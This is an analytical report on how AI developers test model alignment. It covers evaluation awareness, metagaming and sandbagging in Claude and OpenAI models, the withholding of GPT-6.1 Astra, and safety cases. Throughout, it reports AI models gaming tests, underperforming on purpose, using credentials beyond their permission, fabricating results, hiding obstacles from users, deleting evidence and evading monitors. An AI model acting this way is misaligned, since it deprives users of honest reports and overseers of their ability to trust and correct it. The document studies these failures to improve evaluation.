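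Monitoring a model's chain of thought misses some cheating, even when the chain of thought is untouched. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's survey *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. A monitor that relied on such rationales would miss the other 28%. Explicit rationales may also be getting rarer, since OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the model's reasoning.

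Højmark and colleagues' method is one candidate, because it compares what a model does under opposite beliefs and doesn't depend on what the model writes. It requires access to checkpoints and the ability to train them, which outside testers rarely have. It would also lose its value if a developer began rewarding models for a small grader gap.

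## Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later models that recognise a test

A model can behave well to please a grader only if it suspects that it is being tested. Researchers call a model's recognition of a test "evaluation awareness". It became a practical problem in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which improved by more than 50% on Anthropic's main measure of misaligned behaviour compared with Claude Sonnet 4, the company's previous best. Sonnet 4.5 also told its testers fairly often that it thought it was being tested. In the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic tried to find out how much of the improvement depended on that suspicion.

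### What the model noticed

Much of the evidence came from an automated auditor, an AI agent that invents a situation, plays the other people in it and gives the tested model tools. Anthropic ran more than 600 such investigations on each model and had Claude Opus 4.1 grade the transcripts. In one test for political flattery, the simulated user kept stating a strong opinion and abandoning it as soon as Sonnet 4.5 gave a nuanced answer. The third time, Sonnet 4.5 replied that people don't really change their minds like this and that it suspected a test.

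Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test, or refused to go along with the scenario for that reason, in about 13% of the auditor's transcripts. Two outside organisations also tested early versions at fairly short notice. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model commented on being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, against 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research found unambiguous references to being evaluated in 58% of cases, against 22% for Opus 4.1. These rates differ partly because some scenarios are much less believable than others, and many of those that Sonnet 4.5 recognised as tests would have made a human suspicious too. Anthropic's awareness scores were about 25% higher before it filtered out some of the auditor's least plausible messages.

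A model can mention tests more often without being better at recognising them. When the AI Security Institute asked Sonnet 4.5 outright to tell tests from real use, it did about as well as earlier models, so much of the increase may have been in how readily it voiced a suspicion. A model can also recognise a test silently. Anthropic looked for this by exaggerating the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. Before a model writes each word, it scores every word that could come next, and Anthropic replaced those scores with

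Sonnet 4.5's score + α × (Sonnet 4.5's score − Sonnet 4's score).

Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary Sonnet 4.5, and setting it to 1 doubles the difference from Sonnet 4. In one scenario, the ordinary model analysed some company emails, while the exaggerated version wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. This suggests that a weaker form of the suspicion was already present in the ordinary model, though the exaggeration could also have created it.

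### Suppressing the recognition

Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to find out whether recognising a test changed its behaviour. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into patterns called features, which tend to respond to particular kinds of content. On misalignment tests, several features connected with fakery and fiction were more active in the final model than in an earlier checkpoint, including one that responded to fake or suspicious content and another that responded to machine-generated text.

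The researchers chose ten features that seemed related to recognising a test. They derived four more patterns by comparing the model's activity on paired sentences, such as one calling a scenario fictional and one calling it real. They then reran the tests, each time pushing the model's activity away from one of these 14 patterns.

| Test | How often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, normal model | Highest rate with a pattern suppressed | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4 |
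|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 "honeypot" prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 prompts on research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Prompts on financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | None given |

The honeypot prompts tempt the model to misbehave for its own benefit, such as by deleting evidence against itself. Suppressing any of the 14 patterns made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often on these prompts, and suppressing some of them also made it misbehave. This suggests that recognising the test had been preventing some misbehaviour. To check whether any disturbance would have had the same effect, Anthropic suppressed ten random features with the same strength as the chosen ones. This reduced mentions of tests by less, and the model took no misaligned actions.

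That control rules out the simplest objection but leaves others. A feature for suspicious content may also help a model detect real fraud, so suppressing it could make the model easier to deceive outside tests too. Anthropic similarly worries that the patterns might mix recognition of tests with ethical behaviour.

The intervention may also damage the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the model works for a company whose techniques it has been leaking to students, and it can delete the evidence during a maintenance window. Sonnet 4.5 normally refuses. With one pattern suppressed, it finished its routine work and deleted the files without writing anything about whether it should. Unaltered models that misbehave in these scenarios usually reason about it first, so the altered model may have been taking every action available. Confusion can't explain every case, because in another scenario,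 with the suspicious-content feature suppressed, the model decided to train on user data marked "DO NOT USE" and wrote that this violated the policy.

The exact percentages are not very informative. Anthropic adjusted the strength of the intervention by hand to get the largest effect that didn't garble the answers, and 8–9% is the highest of 14 results. With only 100 prompts, the difference from Sonnet 4's 11% is also too small to show which model is better. The comparison on research sabotage is more reassuring.

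The experiment could also understate how much recognising a test improves the model's behaviour. Anthropic repeated it on an earlier checkpoint of Sonnet 4.5, where suppressing almost any of the patterns stopped the model from mentioning tests at all. Misaligned actions rose more than in the final model, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic concludes that later training improved the model's behaviour partly for reasons unrelated to recognition. But if recognition was harder to suppress in the final model, enough of it may have remained to limit misaligned actions.

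Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test wouldn't solve the problem, because fewer than 20 runs on the honeypot prompts would remain. Even 20 runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, which is higher than Sonnet 4's.

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour was "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness". The model may not have been pretending, since noticing a test might simply have reminded it of its principles. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* (thezvi) that recognition was not the main cause of the improvement, because the model also did better in situations that could easily have come from real use. He is probably right, but a developer still can't treat zero misaligned actions in these tests as an estimate of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

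### Training on situations that resemble the tests

Anthropic could not fully explain why the model recognised tests. It expected a connection with its safety training, which it had expanded to cover behaviours "broadly similar to some of those tested here". As some evidence for this, it searched the model's behaviour from the later stages of training and found similar remarks about tests, mostly in training environments about high-stakes decisions by AI agents.

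Training of this kind can make a test unreliable even if no test question leaks. Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 fictional office scenarios in which an AI can hide its mistakes, and rewards it for admitting them. The company then tests the model on 50 new scenarios written by the same staff. The model may have learned to be honest, or it may have learned to refuse to hide mistakes whenever emails mention both an audit and an unlogged maintenance window. It gets a perfect score either way, but a customer whose office looks nothing like the ones in the scenarios will benefit only if the model learned to be honest.

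The Sonnet 4.5 card presents the link between test awareness and safety training as an expectation, not a finding. A direct test would be to retrain the model from the same checkpoint without the environments that resemble tests, then compare awareness and behaviour on scenarios written by other people. Leaving those environments out permanently would also remove training that teaches the model not to misbehave.

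It might not be enough either, because models can learn to recognise alignment tests without being trained on alignment environments. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) follows part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training and without alignment environments. On alignment tests from OpenAI's work with Apollo Research, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this period. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not started describing every test as an alignment test.

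Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on about 52,000 prompts in which a model could, for example, blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It reported that the model took deceptive actions only twice. Anthropic did not publish full results from these tests for Claude Haiku 4.5. The prompts were variations on three basic scenarios, and the model had recognised all three so often that the company didn't trust the results to represent real situations.

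This was the honest decision, and it shows how little 52,000 prompts can prove when they repeat the same few scenarios. But a developer that drops a test because a model recognises it has to replace it, or the models that are best at recognising tests will be tested the least.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

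### Reasoning about whoever is watching

OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about rewards or oversight that aren't part of the scenario, whether or not the model has decided that the scenario is a test. In one task that prohibited code, a checkpoint of o3 considered whether anyone would see if it used code anyway, and decided it had better comply. Such reasoning would matter in real use too, because a model that obeys only when it expects monitoring may misbehave when it thinks nobody is watching.

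During o3's capability training, metagaming increased on both capability and alignment tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In one test, the model records values above a permitted limit and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. Metagaming on this test rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

Despite its metagaming, o3's misaligned actions also stayed common or became more frequent in many of the alignment tests. In one test, the model answers a private survey about its preferred upgrades, then must give a copy to a safety board that will deny the upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. o3 increasingly reasoned about hidden checks and rewards, but falsified its answers about as often as before.

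By the time OpenAI released o3, metagaming on the log test had fallen from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. Safety training may have fixed the problem, or the model may have stopped writing down its reasoning about graders. OpenAI is still working on ways to distinguish these two explanations. On an impossible programming task, where the model has an incentive to claim success, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

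Models seem to write down metagaming only rarely in ordinary use. OpenAI flagged it and confirmed it by hand in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

### When suspicion lowers the score

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes a study in which models behaved worse in a test than in real use, whereas the usual fear is that a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

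The models wrote that they were in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Even the rates for the real cases are far above those for ordinary traffic, perhaps because a mid-task warning can look like a test.

The model's guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised the test. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that it was supposed to respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought it was supposed to resist prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads). Ignoring the warnings would make sense if the model believed an attacker had planted them.

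This explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers didn't assign the guesses at random, so a clearer warning may have led to both the right guess and the right behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could only roughly match tests with real cases, and that six models are a small sample.

The test was still useful for comparing models, since those that scored better on it also tended to do better in real use. It is much less useful for setting a threshold. Suppose a release criterion requires a model to respect 70% of warnings in real use, and two candidates each score 45% in the test. If one does 10 points better in real use and the other 37 points better, their true rates are 55% and 82%. Only the second meets the criterion, but their test scores are identical.

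The same uncertainty affects OpenAI's newest models. In the system card quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and similar results for both on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. He also thinks it is safe to assume that future Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course, but a comparison of two models is too little evidence for that. Nor is it safe, after Hsu and Arnesen's result, to assume that awareness raised the scores. To find out, OpenAI would need to compare each test with real use.

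### Deliberately low scores

A model that recognises a test is sandbagging only if it also deliberately does worse than it can. Researchers have seen this mainly when the test included a reason to do so. Apollo Research found that Sonnet 4.5 underperformed when it had clues that a high score would lead developers to remove some of its knowledge.

OpenAI studied similar behaviour in o3. In its test, the model answers questions after learning that a high score will block its deployment. Sandbagging rose from 1.7% of runs at the end of capability training to 10.8% in the released model, while metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. The released model therefore did worse on this test, although it had improved greatly on the log test.

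These experiments show that a model can sandbag when it has information that a high score has a downside, but not that it does so in ordinary capability tests. Anthropic reviewed a small sample of Sonnet 4.5's runs on dangerous-capability tests and found no sign of deception or awareness. Still, a model trained on text about developers' threshold policies wouldn't need the tester to hint at the downside.

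Testers can look for sandbagging by reversing the incentive. OpenAI ran a second version of its test in which a low score blocked deployment. References to evaluation increased during training only in the original version, which rewarded a low score. Testers could use the same reversal to check a capability score. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly when high scores block its release and 85% when low scores do, the 60% understates its ability. Two equal scores would be weaker evidence that the model is not sandbagging, because it may not believe what the tester tells it.

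That comparison would be a better test of Mowshowitz's suspicion that GPT-6.2 Astra sandbagged in biology. He sees possible signs of this in the conflict between OpenAI's results and Sequitur's, in the model's answers to the outside evaluator SecureBio, and in some work for the AI Security Institute. But SecureBio found improvements in some areas and declines in others, which one would also expect from a model with uneven abilities.

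### More realistic conversations

Making tests more realistic is the obvious response to models recognising them, but it is difficult because each generation detects more signs of a test. OpenAI reports that its models increasingly spot inconsistent tool results, invented data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a certain behaviour. A test that last year's model did not recognise may therefore need rebuilding for this year's, which makes the two models' scores harder to compare.

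Anthropic addressed some of these weaknesses in a paper on 13 November 2026, which Kumari describes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. It argues that you can learn too little about real conversations from single questions and refusal rates. For example, a user planning a romance scam might claim to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and the aim is clear only from the whole conversation. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on refusal rates but fail a person who needs sympathy and directions to human help.

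Anthropic therefore has one AI model play the user and react to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if it gives any inappropriate reply. This rule is sensible, but longer conversations give the model more chances to fail. A model with an independent 1% chance of giving an inappropriate reply each turn would fail about 5% of five-reply conversations and 18% of twenty-reply ones. A release criterion has to fix the conversation length, or a developer can improve the score by ending conversations sooner.

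The paper also warns that AI models used as judges may prefer longer answers or models from their own company, and may approve a reply that contains harmful information because it also contains a warning. Anthropic had already tried to reduce the bias towards a company's own models for Sonnet 4.5, by running a second set of audits with judges from three companies. Sonnet 4.5 still ranked first, slightly ahead of GPT-5.

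An AI that plays the user can reveal that a conversation is a test, as happened when Sonnet 4.5 noticed that the simulated user had changed its mind three times. Longer conversations give the tested model more chances to notice such behaviour.

### Simulated deployment

Developers can replay real conversations instead of inventing users. In a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation, described in Transformer, researchers take users' conversations with an earlier model and have the new model respond instead. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks from its own employees. In about 0.25% of them, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Such behaviour includes uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results.

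A result like this is easier to use in a release decision than a score from contrived scenarios, because it estimates how often customers would encounter the problem. But the method works less well for agents than for chatbots. Once the new model takes a different action from the old one, the recorded conversation no longer shows what would happen next, and another program has to simulate the tool's reply. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in these replies can reveal to the model that it is in a simulation.

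Old conversations also reflect what people asked of the old model. Customers may give a more capable model longer jobs and wider permissions, so new kinds of failure may not appear in the replay. Very rare failures are also unlikely to appear. A developer would need about three million clean conversations to rule out a disaster that happens once in a million.

Limited use inside a company can reveal some failures that a simulation misses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on difficult problems for long periods. Employees saw it fail in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. This is good practice, but OpenAI warns in its work on metagaming that developers who turn every failure they catch into a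 test, and then improve the model against it, may also be selecting for models that recognise monitoring.

### Auditing by AI agents

OpenAI also gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour. According to Infobae, these agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed validation checks that blocked them, tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricated records without telling the user. An auditing agent can change its approach after each attempt, so the tested model can't rely on having seen a fixed set of scenarios in training.

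The results are hard to turn into a pass mark. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* notes that they depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use. One serious failure found after 10,000 attempts shows that the failure is possible, but not how often customers will encounter it.

A clean audit is even harder to interpret. Anthropic ran 30 open-ended investigations of Sonnet 4.5, in which the auditor could look for anything concerning and typically took about 85 actions. Most found nothing. That could mean there was little to find, or that the auditor wasn't good enough or revealed that it was running a test. A developer can check the auditor by running it on models with planted faults. If it finds only three of ten, a clean result on the release candidate is weak evidence that the candidate has no faults. The release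 criterion should therefore specify a minimum success rate on planted faults and the amount of computing power the auditor gets.

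## GPT-6.1 Astra withheld and GPT-6.2 Astra released

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. The model had behaved badly in the company's own tests. In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, although it was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at one kind of honest reporting. Outsiders can therefore compare a model that failed OpenAI's behaviour criteria with one that passed.

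### What GPT-6.1 Astra did wrong

In a statement reproduced in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the scope and authorisation of its tasks, or on telling users what work it had done. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes an interview in which Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had become worse than GPT-6 Astra in both respects. It pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe, and wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done.

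Two incidents with other OpenAI models are examples of such failures. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a model that was answering routine questions about earnings in a Californian county. It found an exposed API key (a code that gives software access to a service) and used it without permission. When it still couldn't find the figures, it invented some and presented them as facts from a legitimate source. In the other incident, an agent correctly named some large lakes, which would have been enough to pass a test that checked only the names. The task also required a citation, which the agent couldn't supply, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited itself.

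Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness", or continuing to work when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

Neither Jain's statement nor the parts of the interview that reporters quoted include a score or numerical threshold. "Didn't quite" suggests a narrow failure, but readers can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI set the standard before it saw the results.

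### Persistence and permission

A developer can do more than choose a point along this trade-off. Suppose a company gives an agent 100 tasks that each contain an obstacle. In 60 of them, the agent has a permitted way around it, such as a backup copy of a locked file. In the other 40, the only way around it is forbidden, such as using a colleague's password.

| Model | Finishes by a permitted route (of 60) | Finishes by a forbidden route (of 40) | Total finished |
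|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at every obstacle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Older model | 36 | 2 | 38 |
| More persistent model | 54 | 8 | 62 |
| Persistent model that respects limits | 54 | 1 | 55 |

If training rewards the agent for finishing, it learns to use both kinds of route, which turns the older model into the more persistent one. OpenAI's reports on GPT-6.1 Astra fit this pattern. The last model in the table has learned to tell the two kinds of route apart, so it is just as persistent on tasks where persistence is allowed.

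The release criterion needs two thresholds, for example at least 50 of the 60 permitted tasks finished and at most one forbidden action in the 40. If the team looked only at finished tasks, it would pick the model with 62, which is the most dangerous of the four, and if it looked only at forbidden actions, it would pick the one that always stops, which customers would have no use for. The company should set the limit on forbidden actions before it works on persistence, so that gains in usefulness don't become a reason to loosen the limit.

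### Testing whether a model hides an obstacle

OpenAI groups its alignment tests of the GPT-6.2 models by type of failure. Four of the groups closely match tests listed in OpenAI's September system card for GPT-6 Astra.

| Failure | What the tests look for | Tests listed for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Circumventing restrictions | The agent bypasses an explicit refusal or attacks systems outside its task | Respecting automatic reviews; respecting warnings; leaving a honeypot alone during difficult hacking problems |
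| Misleading users | The model conceals or misrepresents an obstacle that kept it from finishing | Coding deception; a broken search tool |
| Improper actions | The agent destroys something, exposes sensitive data or exceeds its permissions | Behaviour in realistic work environments |
| Unauthorised coordination | The agent carries out unauthorised requests from other agents | Proactive searches; engagement with outside agents' messages |

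A fifth group checks whether the model follows OpenAI's Model Spec.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception". A blocker is anything that prevents the model from finishing its task. For example, an agent asked to compile sales figures from four regional offices might find that the northern office's file won't open.

| What the agent does | Honest about the obstacle? | Within its authority? |
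|---|---|---|
| Compiles three regions and reports that the northern file wouldn't open | Yes | Yes |
| Estimates the northern figure and presents it as real | No | Yes |
| Opens the file with a colleague's password and says so | Yes | No |
| Opens the file with a colleague's password and doesn't mention it | No | No |
| Gives up on all four regions and says why | Yes | Yes |

A developer needs separate scores for honesty and authority, because the second and third agents each fail only one. The last agent passes both but is useless, so the developer also needs a test for laziness.

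In this kind of test, unlike many other honesty tests, the grader doesn't have to guess what the model believed. The computer's log shows the failed attempt to open the file, and the grader can compare that log with the model's final report.

The grader still has to decide which obstacles matter. A file that opened on the second attempt isn't worth mentioning, but a missing region changes the total. If the grader only searches the report for a mention of the obstacle, a model can pass by including the northern file in a list of forty trivial problems, which would leave the user hardly better informed. A stricter rule would pass the report only if someone who read nothing else would know that the northern figure was missing.

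### The regression OpenAI accepted

OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that imitate agents' work. But both GPT-6.2 models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to the system card's overview, as quoted by thezvi.

This is close to one of OpenAI's two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, which had also become worse than GPT-6 Astra at telling users what it had done. A rule that a new model may never be less honest than the last one would have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra too, so OpenAI must have allowed for some decline or judged the two kinds of dishonesty differently.

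There are decent reasons it might have done so. Failing to mention an obstacle can be less serious than claiming to have done work that was never done. GPT-6.1 Astra had also become worse at staying within scope, and a model that exceeds its authority and then misreports what it did is more dangerous than a model with only one of these faults.

A higher rate of omission in a test may not mean that customers receive more misleading reports. Suppose the old model meets an obstacle it can't overcome in 30 of 1,000 jobs and hides it 10% of the time, which makes three misleading reports. A more capable model that meets only 10 such obstacles but hides 20% of them makes two, even though its omission rate is twice as high. This holds only if customers keep giving the new model the same jobs. If they give it harder work, it will meet more obstacles, and they may check its reports less carefully because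 it is usually right. OpenAI could estimate how many misleading reports customers would receive by replaying real tasks, as it already does for other kinds of misbehaviour.

OpenAI handled another decline differently. The GPT-6.2 models had become easier to trick into answering prohibited requests, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz notes that this only partly fixed the problem. Still, a developer has options between cancelling a model and releasing it with a known fault. For obstacles that a model leaves out of its reports, a separate program could provide a partial remedy by attaching a list of failed steps to every report.

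The comparison with GPT-6 Astra also sets a low standard. On the day OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute published a study in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes how the model invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, head of the institute's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning because the model was uncertain about this and attacked targets it had described as real. A model that behaves about as well as GPT-6 Astra could therefore still do serious harm if it acted this way on real systems.

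### What changed in seven weeks

OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 system card on 17 November, 50 days after it announced that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. The two outcomes could differ because of the training, the tests, the thresholds or the judgment of the people who decided.

Better training is the most natural explanation. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the root cause of the problems and to use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour. OpenAI also hoped to build further GPT-6 models on the same base model, the version from before this later training. GPT-6.2 Astra may be one of them. But 50 days is a short time to find a cause, retrain a model and test it again, unless work on GPT-6.2 had already begun.

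If the new training did reward honest reports, the usual difficulty is telling whether the model really improved or only practised for the test. The increase in omitted obstacles is mildly reassuring, because heavy practice on the obstacle test would probably have reduced the omissions.

OpenAI seems to have changed at least one test. The September list for GPT-6 Astra doesn't include "Blocker Deception", though the broken search tool on that list sounds like a similar obstacle. Adding a test after a failure is sensible, and readers can compare the new models on this behaviour because OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra as the baseline. They can't compare the withheld model in the same way. The overview compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Astra's faults without giving numbers when it announced that it was withholding the model.

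The remaining explanations are thresholds and judgment, which outsiders can't tell apart without knowing the threshold. OpenAI had more to gain from launching in November than it would have if the new model had only matched its predecessor's benchmark results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had also been under unusual pressure in September, when it was disclosing one incident after another and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to halt the development of ChatGPT. The same borderline result could therefore have looked unacceptable in September and tolerable in November. There is no evidence that this happened, but a written threshold would have ruled it out.

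### Three stages, and the risk before release

A release criterion, however strict, protects people only from models that a company intends to release. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's finding that many of the publicly known incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never meant to release.

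In November, OpenAI described a process that starts earlier. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment. Before a model advances to the next stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review.

The protections vary by stage. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model's alignment, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It restricts the model's privileges, runs its work on virtual machines and disconnects the whole computing cluster from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, reach the internet or contact agents they aren't supposed to.

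Internal deployment removes much of this isolation. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology site, employees can give the model access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then depends more on the model's good behaviour, limits built into the system and live monitoring for leaks and evasion. This makes the step from research to internal use at least as important as public release. An employee's agent may reach fewer people than ChatGPT, but it works much closer to the systems that train and guard the next model. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6.2 system card that research agents may have opportunities to obtain credentials or model weights.

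OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command to stop. It is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own. This is a useful safeguard, but someone has to notice the problem first. When a model in training reached the internet in September, up to 18 minutes passed before a person began looking into it.

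The three reviews are also less binding than compulsory checks. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee, so the company can choose which decisions those bodies see. Of the three steps, the move into internal use needs the firmest rule, because the public doesn't see it happen and customers can't complain about the result.

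Jain told the Journal that OpenAI wants development inside the company to be safe too, but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. A higher bar for public release makes sense for faults such as flattery, which do more harm the more people use the model. That reasoning applies less to a model that exceeds its authority, because this is most dangerous where the model has the most access.

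### From a list of tests to an argument

A model can pass every test on a list without anyone explaining why those tests are enough. A safety case must include that explanation. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and adds that safety cases can also inform decisions about internal use.

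Suppose OpenAI wanted to claim that employees can give a new model access to the company's code without a serious risk of leaks. With a list of tests, it might show that the model never leaked data in 300 prepared scenarios. In a safety case, it would also report how often the model mishandled data in replays of real work, what auditing agents got the model to do when they tried hard, and what fraction of leaks the monitors catch. It would then have to explain how these pieces of evidence together support the claim, and what would follow if one of them failed.

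Suppose the model would attempt a leak in 10 of 10,000 tasks and the monitors caught 90% of attempts in testing. The expected number of successful leaks is then one. But suppose the model hides what it is doing in half of the real attempts, and the monitors catch all five open attempts but only one of the five hidden ones. Then four leaks get through. Both safeguards performed well in separate tests, but the estimate was wrong because it assumed the monitors would work equally well on every kind of leak.

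GPT-6.2 Astra omitted obstacles from its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better at evading monitors of its chain of thought in some tests. In a list of results, these are a few declines among many unchanged scores, but a safety case should consider them together because each one weakens a way of finding out what the model has done. Users rely on the model's reports, monitors on its reasoning, and testers on its behaving as it would in real use. The decline in honesty therefore also makes the unchanged results harder to trust.

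OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. This caution is fair, since an engineer can list most of the ways a valve can fail, but nobody had listed the risk of an agent uploading its own answer and citing it until one did. Mowshowitz similarly worries that OpenAI's guidelines rely too much on listing known risks. He considers the full list a large improvement but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

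IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the September guidelines call for several senior managers to review each safety case, and for any one of them to be able to veto the training run. These managers include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. This is a much firmer check than the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive can decide without the advisory group. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes aren't all held at one level of management. That seems right, because three executives working toward the same launch date may be under the same pressure to meet it.

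OpenAI also wants to use performance reviews to hold the managers responsible for a training run accountable for its safety case and any incidents. This gives them a reason to care about safety, but it could also tempt them to classify an incident as minor. Mowshowitz suggests counting an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. This would make it harder for managers to play down incidents, and it would also record near misses that a company can learn from before anyone gets hurt.

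Another guideline that applies to withheld models is that developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model to generate training data or grade other models. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra from customers wouldn't stop its faults from spreading if it had written training examples for its successor or graded its successor's answers.

The Indian Express reports that the guidelines also call for "specific blocking thresholds" for models that recognise tests. Such a threshold would set in advance the consequence of a rise in test recognition like GPT-6.2 Astra's. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, so OpenAI's strongest written rules about vetoes and thresholds did not apply to the decision to release GPT-6.2 Astra.

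### Whether a withheld model shows that the criteria work

The case for OpenAI is fairly strong. Its tests found the fault before customers did, unlike with the GPT-4o update, and it accepted a commercial setback by withholding the model. Jackson notes that the decision came just before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. He also addresses the suspicion that the announcement was meant to advertise the model's power. He finds signs that investors react badly to safety concerns, so OpenAI had little reason to expect the news to help it.

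But Jackson thinks it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI made the decision at all. A company has a financial reason to sell the best model on the market, and even if OpenAI behaves well, its competitors may use the delay to get ahead. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. One commenter replied that only a model's creator can decide not to release it. The creator can act first, but that doesn't mean nobody else should be able to block a release.

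Jackson is right that one good decision is a poor basis for trust, and this one also served OpenAI's commercial interest, at least partly. According to Mowshowitz, Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, saying the model wouldn't have been good for users. An agent that ignores its instructions and then misreports its work is a bad product as well as an unsafe one. Withholding a model would be harder if customers enjoyed its fault, as they enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery, or if the fault harmed only people who aren't customers.

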